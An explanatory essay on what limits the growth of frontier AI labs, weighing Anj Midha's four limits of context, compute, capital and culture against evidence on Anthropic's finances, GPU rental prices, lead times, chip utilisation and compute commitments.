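# What limits the growth of frontier AI labs: context, compute, capital and culture

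## How a frontier AI lab grows, and the four limits proposed

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of a larger one, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Such a lab grows by repeating a cycle in which it raises money, buys computing capacity (compute), trains a model, sells access to it, and uses the income and what it has learned from customers to build the next model.

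People disagree about what limits the speed of this loop. In spring 2026 the investor Anjney Midha, who co-taught a Stanford course on AI infrastructure, named four limits: context, compute, capital and culture. Context is the task settings, data and checkable feedback from which a model can learn a kind of work. Capital is money from outside the loop, such as equity and debt. Culture is the shared aims and working habits that determine whom a lab attracts, what it puts first and whether people stay.

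### Once round the loop

Midha traces the recipe to the founding of Anthropic. In a lecture on the podcast Frontier Systems, he recalled that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and a colleague called him while they were running research at OpenAI. They wanted to leave and start a lab. Together they worked out how revenue from better models could fund still better ones. Midha then introduced the founders to 22 investors, and 21 turned them down, many asking for proof that the idea worked.

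A new lab has to start with outside money because it has nothing to sell. Anthropic has raised $141 billion so far, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document an American company files before offering shares to the public.

The lab then acquires compute, mostly by renting it. Anthropic agreed to pay $45 billion over six years for capacity at a West Virginia campus (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). For another group of American data centres, the financial group Macquarie and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC will own the buildings and provide the money, while Anthropic pays rent (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*). Contracts like these commit a lab to years of payments before it can know what its next model will earn.

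Once the compute is in place, the lab trains a model and sells inference, which means running the finished model to answer customers' requests. Customers pay by subscription or by the token (a fragment of text, roughly a short word, that the model reads or writes). Most of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from per-token payments, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

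Those customers give the lab income, which buys the next round of compute, and information. Midha's example is a programmer who works alongside a model. The model has the company's code, the history of changes to it and the files on the programmer's own machine, and the lab can observe whether the model finished the job. If the customer permits it, the lab can turn such observations into training material. Midha describes two flywheels that reinforce each other, since a better model attracts more use, which brings in more income and information.

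Either flywheel can fail while the other turns. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but that the company slipped back to an operating loss. More use gave the lab more to learn from, but the quarter left no operating profit to put towards the next round. A lab that learns a great deal but earns too little has to go back to its investors. The opposite can happen to a lab like Mistral, in France. By Midha's account, its founders set out to serve governments and companies whose data are too sensitive to send to someone else's servers, so these customers run the models on their own machines. Mistral gets paid, but it can learn from what the models do there only if the customer chooses to share it. A lab in that position can afford more compute but has to look elsewhere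 for material to train its next model.

Another return path does not involve customers. Mowshowitz thinks the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which models do the research that produces better models. Midha uses the term recursive self-improvement more loosely, to describe a company whose two flywheels have become good enough to drive themselves, whether or not any of its models is superintelligent.

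### How the lab trains a model

Training now has three stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which gives it broad knowledge but does little to teach it what users want. Mid-training adds particular abilities by continuing on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. Post-training makes the model usable through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

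Midha compares reinforcement learning to training a pet, where the trainer gives or withholds a reward without explaining how to do the trick. The method therefore depends on results that can be checked. It suits software well because a program either passes its tests or fails them.

In the lecture, Midha also gave rough figures for how often the leading labs run each stage and how much compute they use for it. The B300 in the table is a recent Nvidia data-centre chip.

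| Stage | How often | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | At least twice a year | About 100,000 B300 chips or their equivalent |
| Mid-training | Two to four times a year | About a tenth of that |
| Post-training | Continuously | Reinforcement learning alone takes almost as much as the rest of the pipeline combined |

The last row implies that reinforcement learning takes nearly half of the compute used in these training runs. If one pre-training run counts as one unit of compute, and Midha's "tenth" refers to all the compute in a mid-training run rather than just the number of chips, then two pre-training runs a year use 2 units and mid-training adds between 0.2 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning would take a little under 2.2 to 2.4 units more, for a total between 4 and 5. Midha named no lab and no source for these figures, so they are best read as an insider's sketch of the industry.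 They also leave out the experiments that come before a big run and all the compute used to serve customers.

The sketch still matters for the argument over limits. Three or four years earlier, Midha said, a lab made a new model once or twice a year. If post-training never stops, a lab can add what it learns from customers to the model soon afterwards, without waiting for the next pre-training run. And if reinforcement learning takes nearly half the training compute, the stage that uses the most chips also depends most on a supply of good tasks. A shortage of tasks would leave a lot of expensive hardware underused.

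### The units: run rate, gross margin and gigawatts

Fast-growing companies like to quote run-rate revenue, which takes the revenue of a recent month or quarter and scales it up to a year. Willison (2026) quotes the Reuters Breakingviews columnist Karen Kwok on how Anthropic does it, on the word of a person familiar with the matter:

run rate = 13 × (sales by usage in the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription income)

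Run rate counts token sales from the last 28 days 13 times because 13 such periods make 364 days, or about a year. A lab that sold $4 billion of tokens in the last 28 days and takes $1 billion a month in subscriptions would report a run rate of $52 billion + $12 billion = $64 billion. The lab has not yet earned that sum, but would over the coming year if nothing changed. Customers who pay by the token can stop at any time.

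When a company is growing quickly, its run rate is well above the revenue in its accounts. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimated Anthropic's run rate at $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Anthropic booked $16.956 billion in revenue for July to September, or about $68 billion when multiplied by four. The two figures cover different weeks, and comparing one lab's run rate with another lab's booked revenue gives the wrong answer.

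Gross margin is the share of revenue that remains after the direct cost of delivering the product. For an AI lab, the main direct cost is the compute used to answer customers' requests. Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, used compute data to estimate Anthropic's gross margin at about 44 percent for the second quarter of 2026. At that margin, $100 of sales leaves $44 to cover training, experiments and researchers' salaries, so a lab can lose money overall even if it profits on every request.

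Engineers measure compute in operations or chips, but the people who sign contracts increasingly measure it in gigawatts of electrical power that a data centre can draw. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The trade press now typically reports such deals in gigawatts too, as in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI work). If a B300 chip needs roughly two kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, the 100,000 chips in Midha's pre-training run draw about a fifth of a gigawatt. Gigawatts are a convenient unit because power is often a site's scarcest resource, but they are a poor measure of work done because each new generation of chips gets more operations out of the same power.

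The cost of a gigawatt depends on whether a lab builds or rents it. Summify's *The Discipline of Delivering Value per Gigawatt*, an automatic summary of another lecture in the Stanford course, puts the cost of building one at about $40 billion. For renting, Midha equated 1.2 gigawatts with about $40 billion of spending on cloud services, or $33 billion per gigawatt, in Latent Space's podcast interview *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*. He did not say how long the contracts run, but he also spoke of assembling a supply of about that size over four years. If the $40 billion covers those four years, a gigawatt rents for about $8 billion a year. Both figures are useful for little more than judging orders of magnitude.

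### Midha's four limits, and his stake in them

Midha asked the Stanford class what limits the capabilities of AI models, which is slightly different from asking what limits the growth of a lab. He moved freely between the two questions because he thinks capabilities and revenue both rise with compute. In the lecture, he also recalled his older recipe for making a model, which was compute, data and algorithms. His newer list broadens data to context, drops algorithms, and adds capital and culture.

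He spent most of his time on context, which he defined as the environment in which an agent acts. Returning to the pet example, he described a dog learning to fetch in a park amid grass, rain and running children, all of which affect how well the training works. He concluded that progress will be fastest where someone can reliably measure and verify what the agent did. He also concluded that the teams that succeed will be those with "unique and defensible access" to some context, while teams shut out of a context they need "will not have a chance".

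He claimed that the industry wrongly treats compute as a commodity. A megawatt of electricity is the same from any supplier, but one type of chip cannot simply replace another, even when both are from the same manufacturer. Labs also find it very hard to forecast how much compute they will need, because training comes in spikes and customers' use rises by day and falls at night. So, he said, the largest buyers take all they can get.

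The lecture did not give capital and culture the same treatment, but Midha discussed both in the Latent Space interview. He worried less about labs having too little capital than about their having too much too early. He thinks Anthropic benefited from its difficulty in raising money because it forced the founders to decide what mattered most, and they chose coding. Labs that never face such a choice, he thinks, end up with the most brittle cultures. He sees culture as what people do from day to day, and thinks it weakens when they stop acting on what they have told their colleagues and the world. Capital is therefore an odd item on a list of limits, since by Midha's own account a lab can benefit from being short of it.

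He has a financial stake in several of these opinions. He was an angel investor in Anthropic at the start, and he told Latent Space that his own fund had put "a few hundred million dollars" into the company earlier in the year. The page for his 20VC podcast episode, *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), in which he also discussed four bottlenecks, lists him on the boards of Mistral, Periodic Labs and five other companies. He told a student interviewer that he spends three days a week at Periodic Labs, a start-up that looks for new superconductors (Murawczyk, 2026, *The Spinodal Moment*).

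The fund belongs to AMP, which Midha founded in January 2026, according to AMP's fact sheet. AMP pools capacity from several cloud providers and meters it out to research teams, an arrangement Midha called "kind of like a dorm meal plan" in Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash*. It owns no data centres or chips. It has raised more than $1.3 billion from backers including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to The Star's *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI ‘grid’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. AMP also supplied the course's compute, according to Stanford University's *CS 153* (2026), the official course page.

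Midha showed the class a list of the labs he had worked with and told them he was biased. The two limits he developed at length, compute and context, fit his holdings rather well. AMP has a business because start-ups cannot easily get compute by themselves, and Periodic Labs and Mistral are bets on context that the largest labs lack. This does not make him wrong, and he has seen more labs from the inside than most of the people who write about them. But his claims about scarcity need support from people without a financial interest in them. His four limits are also a practitioner's checklist, and he does not argue that they are the only ones.

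### How to tell which limit binds

Any of the four could slow a lab down, so it is useful to know which one is the binding constraint. A little more of that input would speed up growth, while more of the others would not.

The idea is easiest to see when a process uses two inputs in fixed proportion. Suppose that each step of improvement in a model takes 1,000 chips and 10 training tasks, and that neither can replace the other. Then

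steps = the smaller of (chips ÷ 1,000) and (tasks ÷ 10)

A lab with 5,000 chips and 30 tasks manages three steps and leaves 2,000 chips idle. Another 1,000 chips would also sit idle, but another 10 tasks would allow a fourth step. Tasks are therefore the binding constraint, and the lab should be willing to pay a good deal for more of them and nothing for more chips. At 50 tasks the two inputs balance, and no single constraint binds because the lab would need more of both to add another step.

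Real labs can often make do with less of one input by using more of another, so extra chips in the example would bring a small gain instead of none. Limits therefore bind to different degrees, and the one that binds most can differ between labs and change within months.

The binding constraint has to be inferred from its effects, because a balance sheet doesn't show it. Its price tends to rise as buyers bid for it. If sellers don't raise prices far enough, buyers queue or sellers ration supply among favoured customers. Stocks of the other inputs pile up unused. Midha told his class that a founder who had raised between $700 million and $1 billion had messaged him that morning, wanting Nvidia H100 chips immediately, at any price. Compute was the constraint for that company that day, since it had plenty of money.

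Each sign can mislead. Prices rise when buyers hoard for fear of a future shortage, which Midha himself believes the largest technology companies are doing, so a high price may reflect expectations more than present need. Idle stocks may be set aside for later spending. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it raised, but he also puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so most of that cash is already needed for them. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, points out that the company's annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend.

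Culture is the hardest limit to test because nobody sells it by the unit, so it has no price or queue. That leaves looking for labs that fall behind despite having enough of everything else, which is how Midha argues. He told Latent Space that many labs have all the cash and compute they need but still cannot release anything at the frontier, and he blamed culture. But this rules out only capital and compute, two of the three other limits on his list. A lab with money and chips but without context, meaning access to good tasks and feedback, would look much the same from outside.

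## The case that compute is the limit

Unlike culture, compute has a price and sometimes a waiting list, so outsiders can check whether it limits growth. The labs say they could sell more inference and run more experiments if they had more chips. Most of the evidence from 2026 supports this claim, at least until the last weeks of November.

Midha's main evidence was a chart comparing public estimates of Anthropic's revenue with its compute. He said in the Frontier Systems lecture that each time the company added capacity, its models improved markedly some 60 to 90 days later, and then revenue jumped. But any two curves that grow exponentially will look correlated, and the causation could run either way, since a company that expects more sales will order more chips. The delay supports his case only a little, because Anthropic must have ordered much of that capacity long before it arrived,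 when it already had some idea of what it would sell.

### Rationed customers

Better evidence is that Anthropic could not fully serve some of its customers. In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users of its Claude models began posting screenshots showing that they had used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that they would reach their limits faster at peak hours, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic also stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* described paying customers facing usage limits and outages.

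Flat-rate subscriptions make the problem worse. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI compute, told Scientific American that a heavy user of ordinary office software costs the provider little more than a light one, while someone who uses an AI model ten times as much costs roughly ten times as much to serve. If ten times as many people each used AI ten times as heavily, the provider would need close to a hundred times the compute. It could respond by raising prices, capping use or sending easy questions to a smaller model. Heim thought the labs preferred caps because they gave every user some access. A cap therefore shows only that demand exceeds supply at the price the lab has chosen.

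Anthropic could hardly have planned for the demand it got. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Anthropic's run-rate revenue at $9 billion at the start of the year and $30 billion three months later. Its spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to about $6 billion in the second, which is fast for spending that depends on data center construction.

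Anthropic's shortage was also partly a choice. Amodei said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, because a lab that did so could go bankrupt if demand fell short. Axios reported that he would rather lose some customers for a while than take that risk. OpenAI had bought more aggressively, and when Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. So in spring, compute was considerably scarcer at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

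Research also had to fit around customers. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, a person familiar with the matter told Axios, although the reason given was cost. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while its coding assistant, Codex, grew to four million weekly developers.

More capacity arrived during the year, but the complaints continued. The research firm Futurum found in November that 62 percent of companies using Claude had had work slowed or blocked in the previous 30 days, against 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Google's Gemini (Patience, 2026). The 62 percent overstates the shortage, because Futurum counted plan allowances along with rate limits and capacity caps, and a lab might well limit use on a cheap plan even if it had chips to spare. The gap between Claude and its rivals is more informative, and it fits with Anthropic's caution in buying compute.

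### What an hour on an old chip costs

Nvidia's H100 went on sale in 2022, and its rental price fell for a long time, as expected when newer chips do the same work more cheaply. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price on one-year contracts then rose almost 40 percent, from a low of $1.70 per chip per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. By then, providers had sold out of every type of GPU that customers could rent without a contract, and buyers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

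Midha told his class the same story in spring, but with different dates. His chart showed prices falling until August 2024 and rising since. Both he and SemiAnalysis do business in this market (SemiAnalysis helps labs find chips to rent), but later readings from other sources confirm that prices rose. Jeong Seung-pil (2026), of the Korean news site iNews24, reported that the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn on 7 September, up 22 percent in a month. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a gap of 79 cents between an index of completed rentals and a sample of advertised prices. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the latest reading, from 28 November.

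| Date | Measure | H100, dollars per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts | 1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts | 2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| Early August 2026 | Ornn's cloud rate | 2.69 | Jeong |
| 7 September 2026 | Ornn's cloud rate | 3.28 | Jeong |
| 16 October 2026 | Completed rentals | 2.74 | EconoTimes |
| 12–18 October 2026 | Advertised rates, median | 3.53 | EconoTimes |
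| 28 November 2026 | Implied rental price | 2.95 | EconoTimes |

The rows mix different kinds of prices, so they do not form a single series. A one-year contract normally costs less per hour than a rental the customer can end at any time, and providers may advertise prices that nobody pays. Still, every price since the summer is well above the 2025 low, even though the chip is now four years old.

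Rents for the newest chips, however, have fallen. The rent for a B300 fell 5.7 percent in the week to 28 November, to $10.85. Two days later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, wrote that Anthropic had handed chips back. He added that SpaceX, which now owns the lab xAI, had cut rents on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. Parekh also expected new American limits on Chinese companies' access to chips to free up capacity for American labs. On 3 December, brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to get rid of capacity (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

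Midha had warned his students about something like this. He showed them price charts for steel, fibre-optic cable and computer memory. In each case, buyers hoarded a scarce new resource until some event caused a panic and the price collapsed. A few weeks of falling rents are not a collapse, and the H100, H200 and B200 all became more expensive in the same week that the B300 became cheaper. But if start-ups are now subletting servers, some of the spring demand must have come from buyers who feared a later shortage.

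### From the chip factory to the town meeting

A chip has to pass through several industries before a lab can use it, and most of them expand slowly. The first is fabrication, where Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In January 2026 it announced that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion, and its customers still wanted more. TSMC is cautious because, according to Heim, a chip factory running below about 80 percent of capacity can ruin its owner, so TSMC tends not to believe a lab that asks for a hundred times more chips. SemiAnalysis reported in April that wafers from TSMC's N3 process, one of its most advanced, were in short supply.

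Memory is the next constraint. AI chips need very fast memory close to the processor, and the servers that house them also need ordinary memory. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the increase in the cost of parts. Some cloud companies decided that new servers would no longer be profitable and delayed or abandoned them, which left fewer GPUs to rent. Heim said that memory makers want to expand but lack clean rooms, and that the few firms able to build such factories are fully booked.

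The machines also need power. Anthropic projected in July 2025 that the American AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Many developers want gas turbines, but after a decade of flat demand, the companies that make them had little reason to keep spare capacity.

A site also needs land, a building and money to pay for both, so a compute commitment can fall through before any chip is switched on. Patience listed two of Anthropic's suppliers that have run into trouble at this stage. Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a lease deadline, and up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale depends on financing that Nscale has not yet found.

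Finally, the neighbours may object. Midha told Latent Space that up to 20 percent of the data centres planned in the United States for 2026 were at risk because of local opposition, though he thought the number somewhat overstated. He liked an idea from Scott Nolan, founder of the nuclear fuel company General Matter, who had suggested charging $4.50 for an hour of compute instead of $4 and giving the difference to the community in cash. At two kilowatts per chip, a one-gigawatt campus holds about 500,000 chips, so the surcharge would raise

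500,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $0.50 ≈ $2.2 billion a year

if every chip were rented all year. Few towns would find that sum trivial. It would add an eighth to the lab's bill, which is a modest premium if the alternative is no data centre.

In spring the tightest constraint was probably memory. Its price had risen far more than GPU rents had, and the shortage stopped some operators from installing servers at all. The main constraint in December is less clear. Unsold servers already contain their chips and memory, so a shortage of either cannot explain why they are unsold. A shortage of powered buildings could, but it should also raise rents for chips that are already housed, and rents on the newest chips have been falling. The immediate obstacle seems to be that buyers will not pay what sellers ask. Memory and advanced chips are still the most likely to be the tightest constraint over the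 next year or two, because both depend on factories that take years to build.

### Does each tenfold increase add a year?

Epoch AI based a forecast on these delays, using figures from mid-2025. Its argument starts from lead time, the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it. A small project can rent GPUs almost immediately, while a very large one has to wait for new power plants or even new chip factories.

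| Main constraint | A lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

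In the table, lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in spending. The second step in the argument is that investors do not know what a lab a thousand times larger would earn, so they would rather pay for a tenfold expansion, see how the resulting models sell, and then decide about the next one. Each round of investment has to wait for the one before it, so the delays from longer lead times add up. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2 times a year, which would have taken it to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch thought that lead times would push the date back to about 2035.

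The slowdown has not appeared so far. OpenAI's capacity tripled in 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts, and slightly more than tripled in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. For 2027, OpenAI forecasts capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts. If that means 12, growth would ease to about 2.5 times a year, a much gentler slowdown than Epoch had in mind.

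One reason for the miss is that some builders were faster than the table allows. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, which Epoch noted as an exception, and SemiAnalysis found that Colossus 2 went from nothing to 200 megawatts in six months. Another reason is that labs stopped waiting for the results of one round before starting the next. Anthropic's amended filing lists roughly $895 billion of compute commitments, which a company would not have signed if it wanted to look at returns after each tenfold step.

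Even so, the argument may still prove correct. The longest delays in the table begin at around $300 billion, which no lab had spent by the end of 2025, and Lambda's missed deadline is the kind of delay Epoch meant. But Epoch conceded that a tenfold increase might add as little as four months, and labs could also grow quickly without new factories by taking over capacity that somebody else was using.

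### Outbidding everyone else

Epoch estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied labs together probably used less than half. The rest ran smaller companies' models, cloud customers' jobs, scientific software and social media recommender systems. If most of the world's chips belong to other users, a lab that is short of compute can outbid them.

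*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch, September 2026) estimates each lab's compute in H100 equivalents, which convert every type of chip into the number of H100s with the same theoretical speed. Its middle estimates for December 2025 were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's lab and 0.62 million for xAI, or about 6.1 million in total. The labs' share depends on how many of the world's chips were actually running. If chips began running three months after sale, the world total was about 16 million and the five labs had 38 percent. If the delay was six months, the total was 12 million and they had 51 percent. It is therefore likely but not certain that the labs had less than half, and the estimates for Google and Meta could be well off in either direction.

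Whether a lab can buy its way out of a compute shortage depends on how soon it needs the chips. If it needs them this week, compute is a hard limit, because most chips are already under contract. SemiAnalysis reported that some customers had renewed their H100 contracts through 2028, and that people who held flexible capacity refused to give it up even after prices rose. Over a year or two, many contracts expire, current users can sublet, and new chips go to whoever signs first. The lab can then get the chips it wants if it can outbid other buyers. If it still goes without, the cause is a shortage of capital or doubt about whether the extra chips would earn enough to cover their rent.

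Some of the other bidders are strong, though. Meta makes its money by using many of its GPUs to choose posts and advertisements, and it won't give those GPUs up cheaply.

In spring Anthropic showed how this works. It agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That was more than it had spent on compute in all of 2025. If the entire sum paid for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be

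$15 billion ÷ (300,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $5.70 an hour

for the equivalent of one H100. The true price must be lower, since the deal includes part of a second site, but it could still be well above the $2.35 that SemiAnalysis recorded in March. Anthropic could not find enough compute at the ordinary price, so it paid a rival lab to hand over a data centre.

One lab can get more chips by outbidding another, but this doesn't increase the total supply, and when several labs bid for the same chips, the main effect is a higher price. Epoch blamed OpenAI and Anthropic for much of the 30 percent rise in GPU prices in early 2026. It also estimated how long the two could keep growing faster than the world's supply of compute. If together they start with 20 percent of that supply and quadruple their own compute each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40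 percent in about two and a half years and 80 percent within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Continuing to quadruple would then require worldwide spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

### Chips that do less than they could

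The other objection is that labs waste much of the compute they already have. Midha made it himself in the Latent Space interview, where he distinguished two measures of utilisation. Node allocation is the share of chips in a data centre that are working on some job. At Google, he said, engineers treated 95 percent as an outage. Model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, measures how much useful work the busy chips do:

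MFU = operations per second that the model's calculations require ÷ the chips' maximum operations per second

Chips fall short of their maximum because they wait for data from memory or from each other, and because a single faulty machine can hold up thousands of others. A lab's effective capacity is its number of chips multiplied by both measures. The table is for a lab with 500,000 chips, all allocated, and a training run that lasts 30 days at an MFU of 40 percent. The last column is the H100's November rent of $2.95 divided by the MFU.

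| MFU | Equivalent chips at full speed | Length of the run | Rent per hour of full-speed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50,000 | 120 days | $29.50 |
| 40% | 200,000 | 30 days | $7.38 |
| 60% | 300,000 | 20 days | $4.92 |

The lab in the first row would need another 1.5 million chips, and about three gigawatts to run them, to match the second row without improving its software. Raising efficiency from 40 to 60 percent would help less, but it would still be equivalent to adding 250,000 chips at the old efficiency.

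The first row resembles a widely reported case. Business Insider first reported on an internal xAI memo that gave the lab's MFU. The Information then cited a person who had seen the figure, about 11 percent in recent weeks, for a lab with around 500,000 GPUs. Later coverage treated MFU as the share of chips in use, although every chip can be busy at an MFU of 11 percent. The headline of Mujtaba's article, *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, suggests that nearly half a million chips sat idle. The blog summary *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026) likewise described the cluster as 11 percent utilised.

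xAI's MFU should be compared with what other labs achieve, not with 100 percent. A researcher at a rival told The Information that most labs found it hard to get past 40 percent, and Mujtaba put Meta and Google at 43 to 46 percent. By that standard, xAI got about a quarter of the work it should have from its chips. The rival researcher still called that appallingly low. Midha's figure for the best labs, 60 to 70 percent, is well above what anyone else reported, and he runs a company that sells better chip utilization. Some of the shortfall may also come from the kind of work a lab does. When a model writes text one token at a time, as it does in reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory, so a lab that does a lot of reinforcement learning will have a lower MFU than one that mostly pre-trains.

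Managers who chase either measure can make matters worse. According to the blog summary, some xAI teams tried to look busy by rerunning tests they had already finished, so their chips did real calculations from which the lab learned nothing.

### Pooling compute like electricity

Midha proposes that research labs share compute. In the early days of electricity, he told Latent Space, each factory had its own generator, often running at half capacity. A steel mill that needed extra power at night and a shoe factory that needed it by day could both save money by sharing generators. His company AMP tries to do the same with compute. Each lab gets a guaranteed base supply and can draw more for a big training run. AMP schedules everyone's use, like the independent operator of a power grid.

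Labs that share chips can need far fewer of them. Suppose that five labs each need 10,000 chips most of the time and 50,000 for one month in every five. If each rents enough for its own peak, together they hold 250,000 chips and use 36 percent of them on average. If they take turns, one lab uses 50,000 while the other four use 10,000 each, so 90,000 chips are enough for all five. This works only if the labs are willing to take turns. If a rival releases a strong new model and all five want to answer it in the same month, the shared pool is 160,000 chips short.

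AMP borrows its method for settling such conflicts from Google, where two of AMP's engineers had built the job scheduler. Teams there spent credits to move their jobs up the queue, and a more valuable job could interrupt a less valuable one. Latent Space's host objected that this internal market had spread compute over many projects when Google should have bet heavily on one, and that this was why Google missed GPT, the line of models behind ChatGPT. Midha replied mostly by talking about researchers Google had passed over, who could now find support elsewhere. That is a fair point in favour of AMP, but it does not answer the objection, because a lab that wants to bet everything on one large run is better off with chips that nobody else can claim.

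The largest labs also have less to gain from pooling compute, because they can use their own chips for training when customer demand is low, as Anthropic already does. AMP's natural customers are smaller labs, which have big training runs but too few users to keep the chips busy between them.

The harder obstacle is one Midha raised himself, that one type of chip cannot simply replace another. He told his class that a commodity needs a common unit, a standard way to deliver it, connections between suppliers, metering and payment, and buyers who can swap one supplier's unit for another's. Compute does not yet have all of these. As evidence he showed that different chips rent at different prices, but that proves little, since a chip that does three times the work should cost three times as much. Stronger evidence is that the prices do not move together. In the week when the B200 rose 4.7 percent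 and the B300 fell 5.7 percent, the H200 rose 14.7 percent and the older H100 only 2.1 percent. If buyers could freely replace one type with another, such differences would quickly disappear.

The mismatch is partly physical. SemiAnalysis notes that some large models run best on Nvidia's newest systems, which link 72 chips so closely that they work almost as one, while H100s can still be better value for training. Colossus 1 contains a mixture of chips, and according to Tom's Hardware it was reportedly so inefficient for training xAI's Grok models that Anthropic uses it for inference instead. Location matters too, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results and sit idle when connections are slow. For now AMP pools compute through scheduling and contracts. These can match an idle cluster with a suitable job, but they cannot turn a few hundred spare H100s in each of 50 data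 centres into the single large cluster that a frontier training run needs.

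## The case that capital is the limit

A lab that cannot find spare chips can usually outbid another buyer if it has enough money. Anthropic has promised to pay about $900 billion for compute and supporting infrastructure, roughly 13 times what it now earns in a year, and many of its suppliers have to borrow to build what it has ordered. If lenders decide the risk is too high, a lab could be unable to grow even with customers waiting and chips available.

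### Ordering before the customers arrive

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will produce. He said the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten, so that it can still pay its bills if demand falls short.

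A lab that follows this rule will often be short of compute. Suppose it thinks that a bad year would leave it $50 billion to spend on compute, while a middling year would bring in enough customers to fill $100 billion worth. If it orders only what it could pay for out of income in the bad year, it buys $50 billion of compute and has to turn away half the demand in the middling one. With another $50 billion in the bank it could order the full amount and still pay its bills in the bad year, though it could do this only once. In general,

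largest safe order = bad-year income available for compute + cash and credit in reserve

So outside money lets a lab order chips ahead of demand. The caps on Claude users in spring 2026 may have begun with a shortage of capital a year or two earlier, because Anthropic could have ordered more chips if it had had more money, even though the caps looked like the result of a chip shortage alone.

### Other companies' balance sheets

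Anthropic owns very little of the hardware it uses. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies buy the chips and put up the buildings. They can borrow the money because they can show lenders Anthropic's promise to pay.

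The simplest form of that promise is a cloud contract with minimum spending. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculated that Anthropic's minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion, or about $34 billion a year if spread evenly. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. The cloud companies still have to build the capacity first, and Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft fails to deliver.

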